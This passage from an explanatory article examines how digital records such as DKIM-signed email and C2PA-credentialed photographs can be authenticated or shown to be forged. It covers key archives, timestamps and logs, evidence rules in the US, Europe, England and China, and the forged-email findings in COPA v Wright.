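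Supporters of publishing the keys reply that people who want lasting proof can choose it. Green points to existing tools that let people sign their own email, and KeyForge would let a domain wait longer before publishing the keys for some messages, or never publish them for contracts and bank mail. This answers Latimer's concern fairly well. It does less for someone like Trivedi, who could not have known in advance which email somebody would invent or alter, and hardly anyone uses the personal tools. The KeyForge paper also notes that reporters can still authenticate selected documents by careful investigation, as they did with handwritten letters. An accused person can do the same, but it would take something like the six months that the expert in Trivedi's case needed.

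Publishing old DKIM private keys would help people falsely accused on the basis of an old email that somebody forged with a stolen key or password. But published accounts of forged DKIM signatures are rare, while unsigned and altered emails appear in court regularly, so for people in Trivedi's position, publishing the keys seems to do more harm than good. It seems much better for the far larger number of people who don't want a thief to be able to prove that their private mail is real.

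### Who publishes old keys

No large mail provider appears to have adopted Green's proposal or KeyForge as of December 2026. The KeyForge team consulted members of Gmail's security team about performance, but Google has not announced plans to use it.

The idea of publishing DKIM private keys has had some support within the IETF. In an August 2020 discussion, Dave Crocker, an editor of the DKIM standard, said that DKIM was for messages in transit and didn't need long-term recovery mechanisms. Brandon Long (2020), in *DKIM key rotation best practice*, replied that publishing a private key was the opposite of recovery and was "a mechanism for plausible deniability". Stephen Farrell, whom Mike Specter (2020) quotes in the same discussion, wrote that he would like to see such a mechanism "well-defined and used".

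The plans for DKIM2 don't call for publishing old private keys. The security section of the November 2026 draft by Clayton and colleagues, who work at Yahoo, Google and Fastmail, includes no such step. Herr recommends replacing keys regularly but doesn't mention publishing the old ones.

A few small domains already publish their retired DKIM keys. The owner of one personal domain explains in *dkim privates* how it releases each key a few days after withdrawing it. Jackson wrote a free program, dkim-rotate, that replaces and publishes keys automatically, and ran it on his own mail server for a year before releasing version 1.0 in August 2023. He estimates that emails signed with these keys remain provable for a few days after sending.

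Some providers replace their keys without publishing the old ones. When diziet tested emails from Fastmail, a signature just over two weeks old still passed, but one nine days older failed because Fastmail had withdrawn the key. Withdrawing a key makes it harder for a casual thief to check a message, but anyone who saved the public key before it was withdrawn can still verify the signature.

Before relying on a valid signature, an examiner should find out whether the domain publishes its old private keys. Jackson's program adds a warning to the header of every email it signs, with a link to where the private key will appear.

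## Keeping records so that a later forgery can be disproved

An examiner can check a disputed record only against material that somebody kept. The engineer could not have obtained a March timestamp in June, and nobody can verify one of Trivedi's emails with a public key that Terago has deleted. People who may later have to disown a record therefore need to prepare before a dispute arises.

A forger may invent a record, alter a genuine one, give it a false date or misuse someone's key. Each of these habits helps with some of those disputes:

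| What to keep | Where it helps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Original messages with full headers | Altered records, and invented ones if the sender usually signs | Storage, and more for a thief to steal |
| Copies with an independent party | Altered records, plus invented ones and misused keys if the collection is nearly complete | A fee, and another organisation that could leak them |
| Old public keys | Altered records whose original has a signature | Almost nothing for one domain |
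| Signatures on everything of one kind | Invented and altered records | Constant discipline, and less privacy |
| Regular timestamps | False dates, later alterations and stolen keys | Nothing, or a fee per token |

Trivedi's Sent folder is a poor place to keep originals, because the copies there usually lack a DKIM signature. If he also sends important emails to an account with another provider, those copies arrive with Terago's signature. But he could delete inconvenient messages from an account he controls, so a collection held by an archiving company or an auditor is more convincing.

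C2PA allows the owner of a signed photograph to add a trusted timestamp after signing, as long as the certificate is still valid, along with evidence that the authority had not revoked the certificate. Together these can keep the photograph's credential valid after the certificate expires. The photographer who took the mayor's handshake picture may have only months to add them.

Signing works best when it covers every record in a narrow class. If Terago signs every contract amendment, an unsigned amendment is suspicious, whereas signing half its email would achieve little. In guidance written with NSA and other agencies, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) suggests using content credentials for crime scene photographs, and a police force could plausibly sign every one. If someone steals the signing key, however, consistent signing makes the thief's forgeries more convincing.

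One timestamp can cover many files, which keeps the cost down. Authorities whose tokens have legal validity usually charge by the number of tokens, according to *Enhancing Email Forensics*, a master's thesis from Turin (Vitale, 2024). Vitale's program can therefore put all its files in one archive, which needs only one token.

### Why old DKIM keys disappear

Domains have good reason to replace their DKIM keys, because anyone can inspect a published key, which makes it a target for attack, according to M3AAWG (2019), an industry group that works against email abuse. Under the DKIM standard, domains should keep the old public key only for "a reasonable validation interval" (quoted in *dkim privates*). That interval is long enough for a message to be delivered and read, but too short for a lawsuit.

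Vitale describes two ways a domain can change its key. It can publish the new key under a new selector and remove the old entry, in which case a later check finds no key. Or it can reuse the selector and overwrite the old key. Overwriting is more dangerous for someone relying on a genuine email, because the software checks the signature against the wrong key and reports that it doesn't match. If the body hash still matches and only the signature fails, an examiner should find out whether the domain has changed its key before suspecting forgery.

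An archive of old keys can solve both problems. ZK Email's *The DKIM Public Key Archive* (2024) explains how one project that builds tools for proving facts about emails built such an archive. Each lookup needs a selector, so volunteers either let the site read their email headers or search them on their own computers. The site extracts each domain and selector, looks up the key and stores it. Contributions from friends and colleagues, plus leaked collections such as the Clinton emails, produced about 9,000 domains and 3,000 selectors.

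The team then combined these selectors with published lists and tried them on the domains of a million popular websites. The search cost $360 in rented computing and brought the collection to about a million keys. The project's *DKIM Archive* page lists 1,189,696 keys from 408,372 domains.

A domain may still be missing, particularly a small one like Terago's whose selector nobody contributed. To save money, the project runs daily lookups only for domains that came from people's mailboxes. For the others, it may have the key from the day of the search but no later ones.

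Anyone who checks an email against an archived key has to trust the archive. DNS entries are unsigned unless the domain adds a signature, and in 2024 the project was not yet saving those signatures. ZK Email acknowledges that its server is the only party that must be trusted. If the archive contained a false key for Terago, an email forged with the matching private key would pass the check.

The project timestamps its entries but writes that this "doesn't add any real security to the keys", since a timestamp can't show that Terago ever published the key. This seems to slightly understate the value of timestamps. If the archive stored the key three years before Munshani and Trivedi fell out, a forger would have had to plant it that far in advance.

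Vitale's program lets a company keep its own archive. Every day the program looks up the keys of chosen domains, saves the answers and obtains a timestamp. It also records the network traffic with the DNS server, so that another expert can check where each key came from. A company that wants to protect only its own email need only save and timestamp its public key whenever the key changes. Since the company has an interest in any later dispute, it should also give a copy to someone outside.

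### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

An archive is easier to trust if it is append-only, meaning that its operator can add entries but can't alter or remove old ones without leaving evidence. Website certificates are already recorded in logs of this kind, and WhatsApp and Apple's iMessage use related logs for the keys that protect messages.

The operator combines the entries' hashes in pairs, as Bayer and colleagues proposed for timestamps, until one hash, the root, remains. The operator then signs and publishes the root.

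Suppose Terago logs the hash of every email it sends, and the log has about a million entries. To prove that an email is in the log, Terago supplies the 20 other hashes needed to compute the root from the email's hash. The checker computes the root and compares it with the published one. With SHA-256 the proof takes 640 bytes, and doubling the size of the log adds one hash.

A similar calculation shows that nobody has changed the log's earlier entries. Suppose the log has four entries on Monday and eight on Tuesday. Tuesday's root is made by hashing together the hashes of the log's two halves, and the hash of the first half is Monday's root. Terago supplies the hash of the second half, and anyone who kept Monday's root can hash the two together and compare the result with Tuesday's root. If Terago has altered one of Monday's entries, they won't match. Other numbers of entries can require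 a few more hashes.

As with a daily timestamped log, Terago could still keep two versions, so outsiders need to save the roots and compare them.

A log of keys helps expose a certificate or key issued to someone else in Trivedi's name. His phone can check regularly that the log lists only keys he made. The log doesn't stop anyone from adding a false key, but if one appears, he can object before anyone uses it against him.

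### Proving that an entry is absent

An accused person usually wants to prove that something is not in the log. If entries are in order of arrival, as in the certificate logs, the only way to prove this is to read the entire log. Sorting the entries avoids this, because a given entry could then be in only one place.

Suppose Terago sorts its million hashes, and the hash of the email that Munshani produced begins with 7c41. Terago shows that the entries beginning 7c3e and 7c58 are next to each other in the log. The disputed hash would have to lie between them in a sorted list, so it is absent. The proofs of the two positions overlap, so together they take between 19 and 38 hashes.

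The proof fails if the operator puts an entry out of order, so someone independent has to check the sorting. Logs of messaging keys generally avoid this by giving every possible entry one fixed place, so an empty place proves that the entry is absent. New entries would also shift existing ones in a sorted list, so Terago could make a new list each evening and record its root in the append-only log.

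An email's absence from the log doesn't show that Trivedi never made the promise, because he could have made it from a private Gmail account or in a text message. An email that did pass through Terago's server would also seem to be absent if a mailing list had changed one character in Munshani's copy, because the copy's hash would no longer match the logged one. An examiner should therefore also search by the message's identification number, date and recipient.

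How much the missing entry matters therefore depends on the log's coverage, even if the cryptography is sound. Suppose the log holds nearly all of Trivedi's work email and no forgeries, but he would have sent a promise like this one through the logged server only 60% of the time. A missing entry is then 2.5 times as likely if the promise was forged as if it was genuine, which raises a 50% probability of forgery to 71%.

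Major browsers reject website certificates that come without evidence of logging, so anyone who wants a working certificate has to put it in a log. Email has no such rule, and people can read and believe an unlogged message like any other. Two companies could create a similar rule for their own dealings by agreeing to act only on amendments that appear in a shared log.

### Signatures that identify people

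Records that protect someone from a forger also help a thief prove that stolen mail is real, as Matthew Green complains in *Ok Google*. Key archives add to the problem because they let strangers check old mail even after its key has been withdrawn. ZK Email wants journalists to use its archive for such checks, and lawyers have already asked it for old keys. A private person who fears theft more than forgery may reasonably prefer to keep fewer records.

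Content credentials carry a different risk, because they may reveal who took a picture. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a September 2025 World Privacy Forum review by Kate Kaye and Pam Dixon, describes how C2PA removed named people from its core specification in January 2024. A month later, a separate group began writing an add-on for people and organisations that want their names attached. The add-on can draw on driver's licences and social media accounts. IPTC describes it as supporting privacy as well as attribution.

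C2PA lets people remove some details, such as a location, but not the list of editing actions. The credential records that something was removed. Kaye and Dixon also quote an expert who tested credentials on an election observation mission and warned of "the threat of persecution through metadata", since the data can identify a particular phone and its owner.

WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* (2026) illustrates such dangers with seven fictional scenarios. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) quotes one about a documentary filmmaker whose distributors require a C2PA editing program. She enters her name when she installs it, and by default the program attaches her account details to every file she exports. Months later she anonymously sends a press freedom organisation a clip of managers confronting workers,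 but the file contains her name.

In another scenario, a human rights organisation takes great care to protect its staff in a war zone, but its footage carries the signature of an unusual tool. Few other people in the region use that tool, and its signature also appears in the organisation's public archive. This pattern across files reveals the organisation's identity, even though no single file does.

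C2PA does not appear to have answered either report directly, but it had already addressed many of the same worries. In a June 2024 assessment of possible harms, C2PA (2024) wrote that "No sensitive information is required in C2PA workflows". It recommended letting creators opt in, preview what a credential will contain and delete it from online stores. One of the specification's drafters told the World Privacy Forum, in a discussion of forged credentials rather than privacy, that people should judge the specification separately from the products that use it.

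That distinction is fair, but it doesn't help the filmmaker. Her program could meet the specification and still expose her, because C2PA's recommendations would have protected her only if the program's maker had followed them. C2PA also lets the operators of online stores set their own privacy policies.

WITNESS helped to develop credentials and does not want to abandon them. Gregory recalls that the group and its partners began building trusted-camera tools about fifteen years ago, after people dismissed real footage from places such as Syria as fake. But a signature would often endanger the people who most need to prove that a recording is genuine.

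Better cryptography could reduce the conflict. Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, explains that Google's Pixel 10 uses a new certificate for every picture, so a stranger can't link two pictures to the same phone, though the authority that issued the certificates still can. Paquin built a prototype that replaces the signature with a proof that the picture was signed with a trusted certificate, without revealing which one, but current checkers can't read that proof.

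Until they can, a photographer in danger could keep the original private and timestamp its hash, although the timestamping service may still log the IP address the request came from.

### People who cannot sign

Widespread signing could also harm people who never sign. C2PA acknowledges in its assessment that older devices, the cost of software and the difficulty of getting a small tool onto the trust list could exclude people. It also warns that credentials may reinforce an existing habit of believing professionals over community sources. Fortune's *Big Tech’s C2PA content credentials standard for fighting deepfakes* (2025) says that although signing is technically optional, content from people who decline could be marked as less trustworthy.

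Signing a picture with a certificate that is not on the accepted list can be as damaging as not signing it. An electoral researcher told the World Privacy Forum that some of the observation mission's pictures would have carried warnings of "unknown" origin for this reason, and that the warnings would make viewers distrust them.

Much of this harm would come from applying one group's signing rate to another. Suppose that news agencies sign 90% of their pictures, bystanders sign 5% of theirs, and no forger can sign. A missing signature then has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favor of forgery for a picture that supposedly came from an agency, but only 1.05 for one that supposedly came from a bystander. An editor who used the agency's ratio for both would raise the probability that the bystander's picture was forged from 50% to 91%, instead of 51%. Castellanos and Santos wrote in November that most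 content still carries no provenance information (*Do We Need a Right to Reality?*, 2026), so for now most content is like the bystander's picture.

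## What the law presumes about signed and timestamped records

When a disputed record reaches an American court, the judge first decides whether the jury may see it (admissibility), and the jury then decides whether it is genuine (weight). Someone who disowns a record can lose on admissibility and still win on weight. A presumption, which is a rule that treats a fact as true until the other side disproves it, can prevent that.

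### The low bar for showing a record to a jury

Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets the test for admission in US federal courts, and many states have a similar rule. The party offering a record needs enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find that the record is what that party says it is. The judge doesn't have to be convinced of this. *What Every Judge and Lawyer Needs to Know About Electronic Evidence* (2015) quotes an appeals court's remark that "the burden to authenticate under Rule 901 is not high".

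The sender's address alone is usually not enough to authenticate an email. The party offering the email can also point to a nickname, a signature block, details that few other people knew, or evidence that the supposed sender later acted on the message. Zambrano and Pellafone (2011) object in *Authenticating Challenged E-Mails* that such evidence helps little when someone alleges forgery, because a forged email is designed to look authentic. A recipient who had altered an email could still truthfully testify that the sender's address appeared when they pressed "reply".

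Courts rarely exclude a record because of general doubts about technology. In 2006 a federal judge in Washington accepted that somebody could have altered emails embedded in later messages, but admitted them because the defendant had no specific evidence of alteration. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes how the Iowa Supreme Court took the same approach in *State v. Amyda* to a video of a man sexually abusing a sleeping woman. Police never found the device that recorded it or established the file's history, but the woman recognised her bedroom, her clothing and the distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand. The court held that this was enough. The defendant's lawyer had cited well-known deepfakes but offered no evidence that this video was one.

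A sworn denial usually sends the dispute to the jury. In a Texas case that Zambrano and Pellafone discuss, a school superintendent swore that an email was not genuine, and a parent swore that she had received it through a school employee. The appeals court left the jury to decide whether the email was genuine.

A court can exclude a disputed record when the challenger has better evidence. In *Brown v. Great-West Healthcare*, employees offered paper copies of 11 racist emails that three colleagues denied sending or receiving. The company's expert found otherwise identical emails on its system without the racist remarks, and one of the plaintiffs had access to a supposed sender's account. A federal court in Georgia excluded the paper copies. The company had argued that, because it had evidence of forgery, the employees had to do more than meet the usual low standard. A proposed federal rule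 would now require something close to this for AI fakes.

### Certificates for machine records and exact copies

Since December 2017, two rules have let a proponent authenticate a record with a written certificate from a qualified person instead of calling a witness. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic process generates, such as a mail server's log. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, and the person certifying the copy normally compares its hash with the original's. The proponent must give the other side notice and a fair chance to challenge the certificate.

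Suppose Munshani obtains a certificate that the email he gave the court has the same hash as the one in his mailbox. This shows that he copied the file accurately, but a forged email can be copied just as accurately as a genuine one. Trivedi should therefore ask which step the certificate covers. The parties dispute whether the email reached Munshani's mailbox from Terago, not whether he copied it accurately for the court.

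Trivedi can use the same rules. A certificate could get Terago's sending log admitted without testimony from its administrator, and the jury could see that the log doesn't list the email. Munshani could still argue that the log was incomplete. The official note to Rule 902(13) says a certificate does not prevent an objection that the information is unreliable.

Under Rule 901(b)(9), a party can also introduce the result of a signature check with evidence that the process produces an accurate result. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a study of federal opinions from 2020 to April 2026, discusses a memo to the federal rule-makers about abolishing this provision. The memo criticises the provision for confusing authenticity with reliability, but warns that abolishing it could make simple machine records harder to authenticate.

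### After the jury sees the record

A court can admit a record without finding it genuine. Trivedi could still show the jury that the email lacked a signature or that Terago's log didn't list it. If Munshani needed the email to prove a promise, he would have to persuade the jury that the promise was more likely made than not. Trivedi would not have to prove forgery, and a jury that found the two possibilities equally likely should find against Munshani on that point. Trivedi would normally have to prove forgery only if he wanted something more, such as a penalty against Munshani.

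This protection depends on jurors weighing the evidence well. In a forthcoming article summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), three Florida State University scholars point out that the federal rules rest on an unstated assumption that judges and jurors can tell genuine media from synthetic media well enough for the process to work.

### A proposed rule for deepfakes

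The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has drafted a tougher test for suspected AI fakes. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, sets out the working text of Rule 901(c), which has two steps:

1. The challenger presents enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI fabricated all or part of the item.
2. The proponent must then persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic.

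Suppose the mayor has met the first requirement for the envelope picture, and the judge thinks there is a 40% chance that the picture is genuine. The jury would see it under the present rule, because a reasonable juror might still accept it, but the judge would exclude it under the draft.

A witness's word would not ordinarily be enough at the second step, because the witness may honestly believe that a good fake is real. The rule would also apply to records certified under Rule 902. The challenger would usually have to give notice before trial, and could still dispute the item in front of the jury if the judge admitted it.

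*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts for the committee, has suggested listing eight kinds of fact that could support a challenge. They include odd or missing metadata, inconsistent timestamps, gaps in the record of who held the file, and the lack of an original file when the proponent offers only a copy. The lack of an original would have counted against the husband in the *Loh* divorce, who had only PDFs of his emails.

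Judges would need to be more careful with missing metadata and ask, as with a missing credential, how often genuine files of the same kind lack it.

### Whether to shift the burden

The main argument for Rule 901(c) is that anyone can now make a convincing fake cheaply, and jurors struggle to spot one. At the committee's meeting on October 15, 2026, Shira Anderson of OpenAI said she did not expect any future scientific method to detect AI images. She added that each company has its own watermarking system, so there is no universal check. Another argument is that the party offering a recording can often explain where it came from better than the opposing party can.

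The main argument against acting now is that few such disputes have reached federal judges. In a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, only 15 of 931 judges reported that a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or recording as a deepfake, and most of them had seen it only once. *Amyda* also suggests that existing rules can handle an unsupported challenge.

Brinsa replies that the survey could not count fakes that nobody challenged. He describes a Texas case in which an informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that led to an indictment. The government later dropped the case, and the committee learned of it only because a judge mentioned it in the survey. Nobody has established that the informant used AI.

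That uncertainty is a problem because the draft covers only fabrication by generative AI. The forged email in Trivedi's name dates from before such tools existed, and ordinary software was enough to alter the PDFs in *Loh*. Rule 901(c) would protect the mayor if a forger added the envelope with an AI tool, but not if the forger used a conventional photo editor. A victim often cannot tell which was used. The committee is considering whether to cover all AI, but that would still leave out forgeries made with conventional software.

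A rule that covered every kind of fabrication would be fairer to people who disown a record. It would also lead to more challenges to ordinary emails and texts, though the first step should stop those based only on a denial. Someone who can't afford an examiner could find that step hard. Capra's list would help them because it also includes independent evidence that contradicts the item, such as a witness who was with the mayor at the time.

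The draft does less about the liar's dividend. Its accompanying note relies on judges' existing power to stop lawyers from telling jurors, without evidence, that they can't believe anything they see.

Rule 901(c) is still a working draft, and the committee has not approved it even for public comment. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" their work on AI rules.

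### A proposed rule for AI analysis

Another proposal, Rule 707, concerns evidence that is acknowledged to be AI output. Suppose the mayor's assistant runs the envelope picture through an AI detector and wants to tell the jury that the detector scored it as 94% likely to be fake. The assistant may not know how the detector works. An expert who gave the same opinion would have to satisfy Rule 702, which requires sufficient data and reliable methods. Rule 707 would apply those requirements to the detector's output.

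The original version covered "machine-generated" evidence, which most commenters thought too broad. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) reports more than 70 written comments. The revised text covers only AI and normally requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result. In exceptional cases, other proof would be enough, such as convincing validation tests. The revised text probably would not cover a DKIM check, because the check performs a fixed calculation and makes no prediction.

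The Justice Department opposed the original proposal. It argued that Rule 702 already covered such evidence and that the new rule addressed a speculative problem (Williams, 2026, *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*). The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties already present AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. In May 2026 the committee chose to study its revised text further instead of publishing it for comment, so neither AI rule is in force.

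### Rules that some states already have

Since August 2025, Louisiana has required lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify evidence before offering it to a court. This could help someone like Trivedi before a forged email reaches a jury, but it doesn't change the test for admitting evidence.

Under Vermont law since 2016, a court presumes that a blockchain record is authentic and that the blockchain gives the correct date if a qualified person provides a sworn declaration about how the record entered the blockchain. If the footbridge dispute were in Vermont, the engineer could try to use this law for her OpenTimestamps proof. If the presumption applied, the bridge's owner would have to produce evidence that the record was not authentic or that the date was wrong. The presumption doesn't cover the truth of the contents, so the engineer would still have to prove that the bolts were corroded.

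Canada has so far relied mainly on its existing law. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) describes non-binding guidance that judges should neither accept a claim of fakery just because the technology exists nor ignore it. It cites an Ontario court that rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body camera footage. Ontario is also drafting civil rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes. The text was due in November, according to *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026).

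### What European law presumes

The European Union gives some signatures and timestamps much stronger legal standing. Its eIDAS regulation, which has applied since 2016, reserves the strongest legal effects for "qualified" services. A national authority supervises each qualified provider and includes it on an official trusted list. A qualified signature requires a certificate from such a provider and an approved device that protects the private key. Individuals make signatures, and organisations make seals using the same mathematics.

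| Qualified service | What the regulation provides | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | It has the same legal effect as a handwritten signature | 25 |
| Seal | The court presumes that the data are intact and come from the named organisation | 35 |
| Timestamp | The court presumes that the date and time are accurate and the data are intact | 41 |
| Registered delivery | The court presumes that the data are intact, that the named sender sent them, that the named addressee received them, and that the times are accurate | 43 |

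If the engineer's timestamp is qualified, the bridge's owner has to disprove the March 3 date. If it isn't, it is still evidence, but the engineer has to persuade the court that the authority that issued it was reliable. In either case, the court does not presume that she wrote the report, that its contents are true or that it was the only version.

Article 25 does not presume that the named person made the signature. National law decides that, and countries differ. In Germany, a document with a valid qualified signature is treated as authentic unless the other side shows facts that raise serious doubt that the key's holder made the statement. Italy presumes that the holder used the signing device unless the holder proves otherwise. If somebody signed a contract with Trivedi's stolen device, a police report filed before the signing might be enough to raise serious doubt in Germany. In Italy,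 he might also need evidence of how the thief got his PIN.

None of these articles creates a presumption that an unsigned record is false. The regulation also forbids courts to reject a signature, seal or timestamp as evidence solely because it is electronic or not qualified. European law, like the technology, therefore mainly helps people who rely on genuine records.

### Whether DKIM and content credentials qualify

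None of these presumptions apply to a DKIM signature. It is closer to a company's seal than to a person's signature, but it can't be a qualified seal because it has no certificate. If Munshani relied on a valid DKIM signature before a European court, he would have to explain what it proved, and Trivedi would not start with a legal presumption against him.

An ordinary content credential is not a qualified signature. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva (2026), in *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI*, note that a C2PA signature can count as one only if it has a qualified provider and a qualified signing device. Being on C2PA's trust list does not meet those requirements, because C2PA sets its own policy for the list.

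A credential could still include a timestamp from a qualified provider, and the court should then presume that the time is accurate. The mayor's accuser could rely on the date of the camera's signature, but the court would not presume that the camera had photographed a real event. A broadcaster could also add a qualified seal to its published video. Someone who appeared in a doctored clip could then use the presumption of origin to authenticate the original programme.

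### England and China

In English civil cases, a judge usually sits without a jury, so whether a document is admissible matters less than how much weight it is given. Under the civil procedure rules, a party who receives a document from the other side is taken to admit that it is authentic unless they serve a notice requiring proof at trial. The deadline is the last date for serving witness statements or seven days after receiving the document, whichever is later. If Trivedi missed it, he could be taken to admit that the email was real.

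English courts also presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. This can hurt someone who disowns an entry in a computer record but can't inspect the system that made it. The Post Office relied on its faulty Horizon accounting system to prosecute hundreds of people who ran its branches, many of whom insisted that the losses Horizon showed were not real. If a server log is the only evidence that Trivedi sent an email, he should therefore ask early for the system's fault reports and access records.

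In August 2021, China's Supreme People's Court brought into force rules for online litigation that cover blockchain evidence. A court may find that nobody has altered data since they entered a blockchain if a technical check shows that they match the blockchain record. The other side can overturn this finding with sufficient contrary evidence. A party can also challenge whether the data were genuine when they entered the blockchain.

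### When someone else used an electronic identity

Even a valid signature from a national identity system doesn't always make its owner liable for the debt. Courts in Denmark and Norway have had to decide who bears the loss when a thief or relative borrows money in someone else's name.

In January 2019 Denmark's Supreme Court held that a person was not bound by a loan that someone else had taken out by misusing their NemID, the national login that Danes then used for banks and public services. The law traditionally treats a forged handwritten signature the same way. Even if the lender acted in good faith, the named person is not bound because they never agreed to borrow.

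The lender may then argue that the owner carelessly let someone else use the identity and should pay damages. Norway's Supreme Court rejected such a claim in October 2020, in decision HR-2020-2021-A. One spouse had used the other's BankID, an electronic identity that Norwegian banks issue, to take out a loan.

Norway's parliament has since put most of this risk on financial companies. Under a law in force since January 2023, if someone else misuses a customer's electronic signature, the customer generally pays no more than 12,000 kroner, even if the customer was grossly negligent. This limit does not apply to a customer who took part in the fraud.

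These rules seem fair for consumer loans, because the lender decides how carefully to check a borrower and can spread its losses over many customers. But a person who denies taking out the loan still needs evidence that someone else used their identity, such as login records or records showing where the money went. A company that let its staff share a signing key might get less sympathy than a deceived spouse.

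### Turning standards of proof into probabilities

In the same paper, Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva propose using likelihood ratios to express legal standards as numbers. They would treat Rule 901 as satisfied when the technical evidence is at least ten times as probable if a record is authentic as if it is not. (This ratio favours authenticity, whereas the earlier ones favoured forgery.) The jury would then combine the ratio with its starting odds to decide how much weight to give the record.

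A likelihood ratio of ten raises a 50% probability of authenticity to 91%, a 10% probability to 53% and a 1% probability to only 9%. The test under Rule 901 is whether a reasonable juror could accept the record as authentic on all the evidence, most of which may have nothing to do with signatures. The rule does not require any particular ratio. The *Amyda* video had no known technical history, but the court admitted it because of what the victim recognised.

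The paper's own calculation also goes wrong. It gives a record three scores between 0 and 1, for its credential, its watermark and a cryptographic proof that an approved AI model made it. For domestic courts, the weights on these scores are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The formula for the combined score is:

combined score = 1 − (1 − 0.6 × credential) × (1 − 0.3 × watermark) × (1 − 0.1 × model proof)

A record with perfect scores gets 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.748. The paper divides that by the remaining 0.252 to get a "likelihood ratio" of about 3. The threshold is ten, so the procedure would reject even a perfect record. Yet the paper reports that its system supports admission against the three weakest of its five kinds of attack.

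Dividing a score by its remainder does not produce a likelihood ratio in any case. In the paper's hardest tests, the combined system detected 41.3% of marked files at a target false-alarm rate of 0.1%. A detection would therefore have a real likelihood ratio of about 413, far above the threshold, although the paper calls admission "contestable" at that level. A detection can be strong evidence even if the test misses most marked files.

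The formula also treats a watermark as evidence of authenticity, but the watermarks in the tests identify AI-generated files. Finding one would support a company's claim that its generator made a picture, but count heavily against a claim that the picture was a photograph. The numerical tests also leave out stolen signing keys, so they can't show how much weight a valid signature deserves when the named person says someone else used the key. The paper does describe its thresholds as starting points for each jurisdiction to adjust.

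Courts have more fundamental objections to numerical standards. In a 2013 case about a fire at a recycling centre, England's Court of Appeal rejected a purely mathematical reading of "more likely than not". The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen illustrated the problem in 1977 with a rodeo that 1,000 people attend but only 499 pay for. Any one spectator is 50.1% likely to have sneaked in, but making them pay on this evidence alone would seem unjust, because nothing connects them personally with sneaking in.

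The same concern applies to an unsigned email. In the earlier example with two-thirds coverage, the missing signature alone made forgery 75% likely, which is above the civil standard. But a judge should want some evidence about the particular email before finding it forged. An examiner can still usefully report the likelihood ratio as one piece of evidence for the judge or jury to weigh alongside witness testimony and server logs.

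## How courts have decided forgery disputes

Judges who find that a record is false rarely cite a digital signature. They more often rely on a copy or server log that someone else kept, or on a detail that could not have existed on the record's stated date. An English judge relied on both kinds of evidence in a case about the invention of Bitcoin.

### An email from the wrong year

Craig Wright, an Australian computer scientist, claimed to be Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin. The Crypto Open Patent Alliance (COPA), an industry group, asked the High Court of Justice in London to rule that he was not, and the court agreed. The judge goes through COPA's forgery allegations document by document in the *COPA v Wright Identity Issue Judgment Appendix* (2024). The last document is an email that Wright forged during the trial.

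Wright had relied on screenshots from MYOB accounting software that seemed to show his companies dealing in Bitcoin assets in 2009. COPA argued that he had typed in the entries on March 6 and 7, 2020, just before Ontier, his solicitors at the time, took the screenshots. Wright testified that Ontier had been able to log in since late 2019, but Ontier wrote that it first received the login details on March 9, 2020. Wright replied that he had emails proving otherwise.

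On February 18, 2024, Wright's wife sent one of these emails to his new solicitors, Shoosmiths. In the email, dated December 2, 2019, Wright told Simon Cohen of Ontier about logging in to MYOB.

Ontier's own copies were the strongest evidence that the email was forged. The firm still had the real reply Wright sent Cohen on the 2019 date shown on the forgery, which concerned an old company file and didn't mention MYOB. It also had an email with the MYOB text and the 2019 date, but this had arrived at 11:06 a.m. on February 18, 2024. Servers belonging to Google, Ontier and Mimecast, an email security company, had recorded the time as they passed it along, all within six seconds. Wright sent his own version to his wife 33 minutes later.

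Wright's version contained further signs of its real date. Its header included an identifier in a format that Gmail's servers did not use before February 2022, and its logo contained an encoded time of 10:17 that same morning.

A DKIM check would not have revealed the false date. The times recorded by other companies' servers were much better evidence because Wright had no control over them.

Wright eventually claimed that his email was genuine and that an enemy had sent Ontier a fake copy to discredit it. For this to be true, the enemy would have had to learn that Wright was about to forward the email, perhaps from a bug in his house, and send the copy half an hour before he did. Ontier would also have had to lose the original but keep the rest of the conversation. Wright said hundreds of people had access to his emails, but nobody produced the 2019 message. The judge called his account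 absurd and was "entirely satisfied" that he had forged the email.

Before giving this account, Wright had claimed that the genuine email was spoofed, meaning that its sender was faked. He cited the header entry "received-spf: none", but this normally means only that the receiving server found no SPF list of approved servers for the domain, so it is not evidence of forgery. He also relied on the domain's DNS records, but he had changed them the day before, so they were not evidence of the domain's settings in 2019. He later accepted in cross-examination that the email was real.

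### Checks that counted against Wright

Authentication evidence did help with two of COPA's other allegations. The first concerned a January 2014 email that appeared to come from Satoshi's address at the provider Vistomail. COPA's expert, Madden, found that the email had not come from a permitted source and did not authenticate with Vistomail's server. This was good evidence that Satoshi's account had not sent it, but it didn't show who had.

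Other parts of the header linked the email to Wright. The sending computer's name was "cwright", its internet address appeared in many of his other emails, and the surviving copy came from his inbox. Wright agreed that the email was fake but denied making it, and the judge did not believe his denial.

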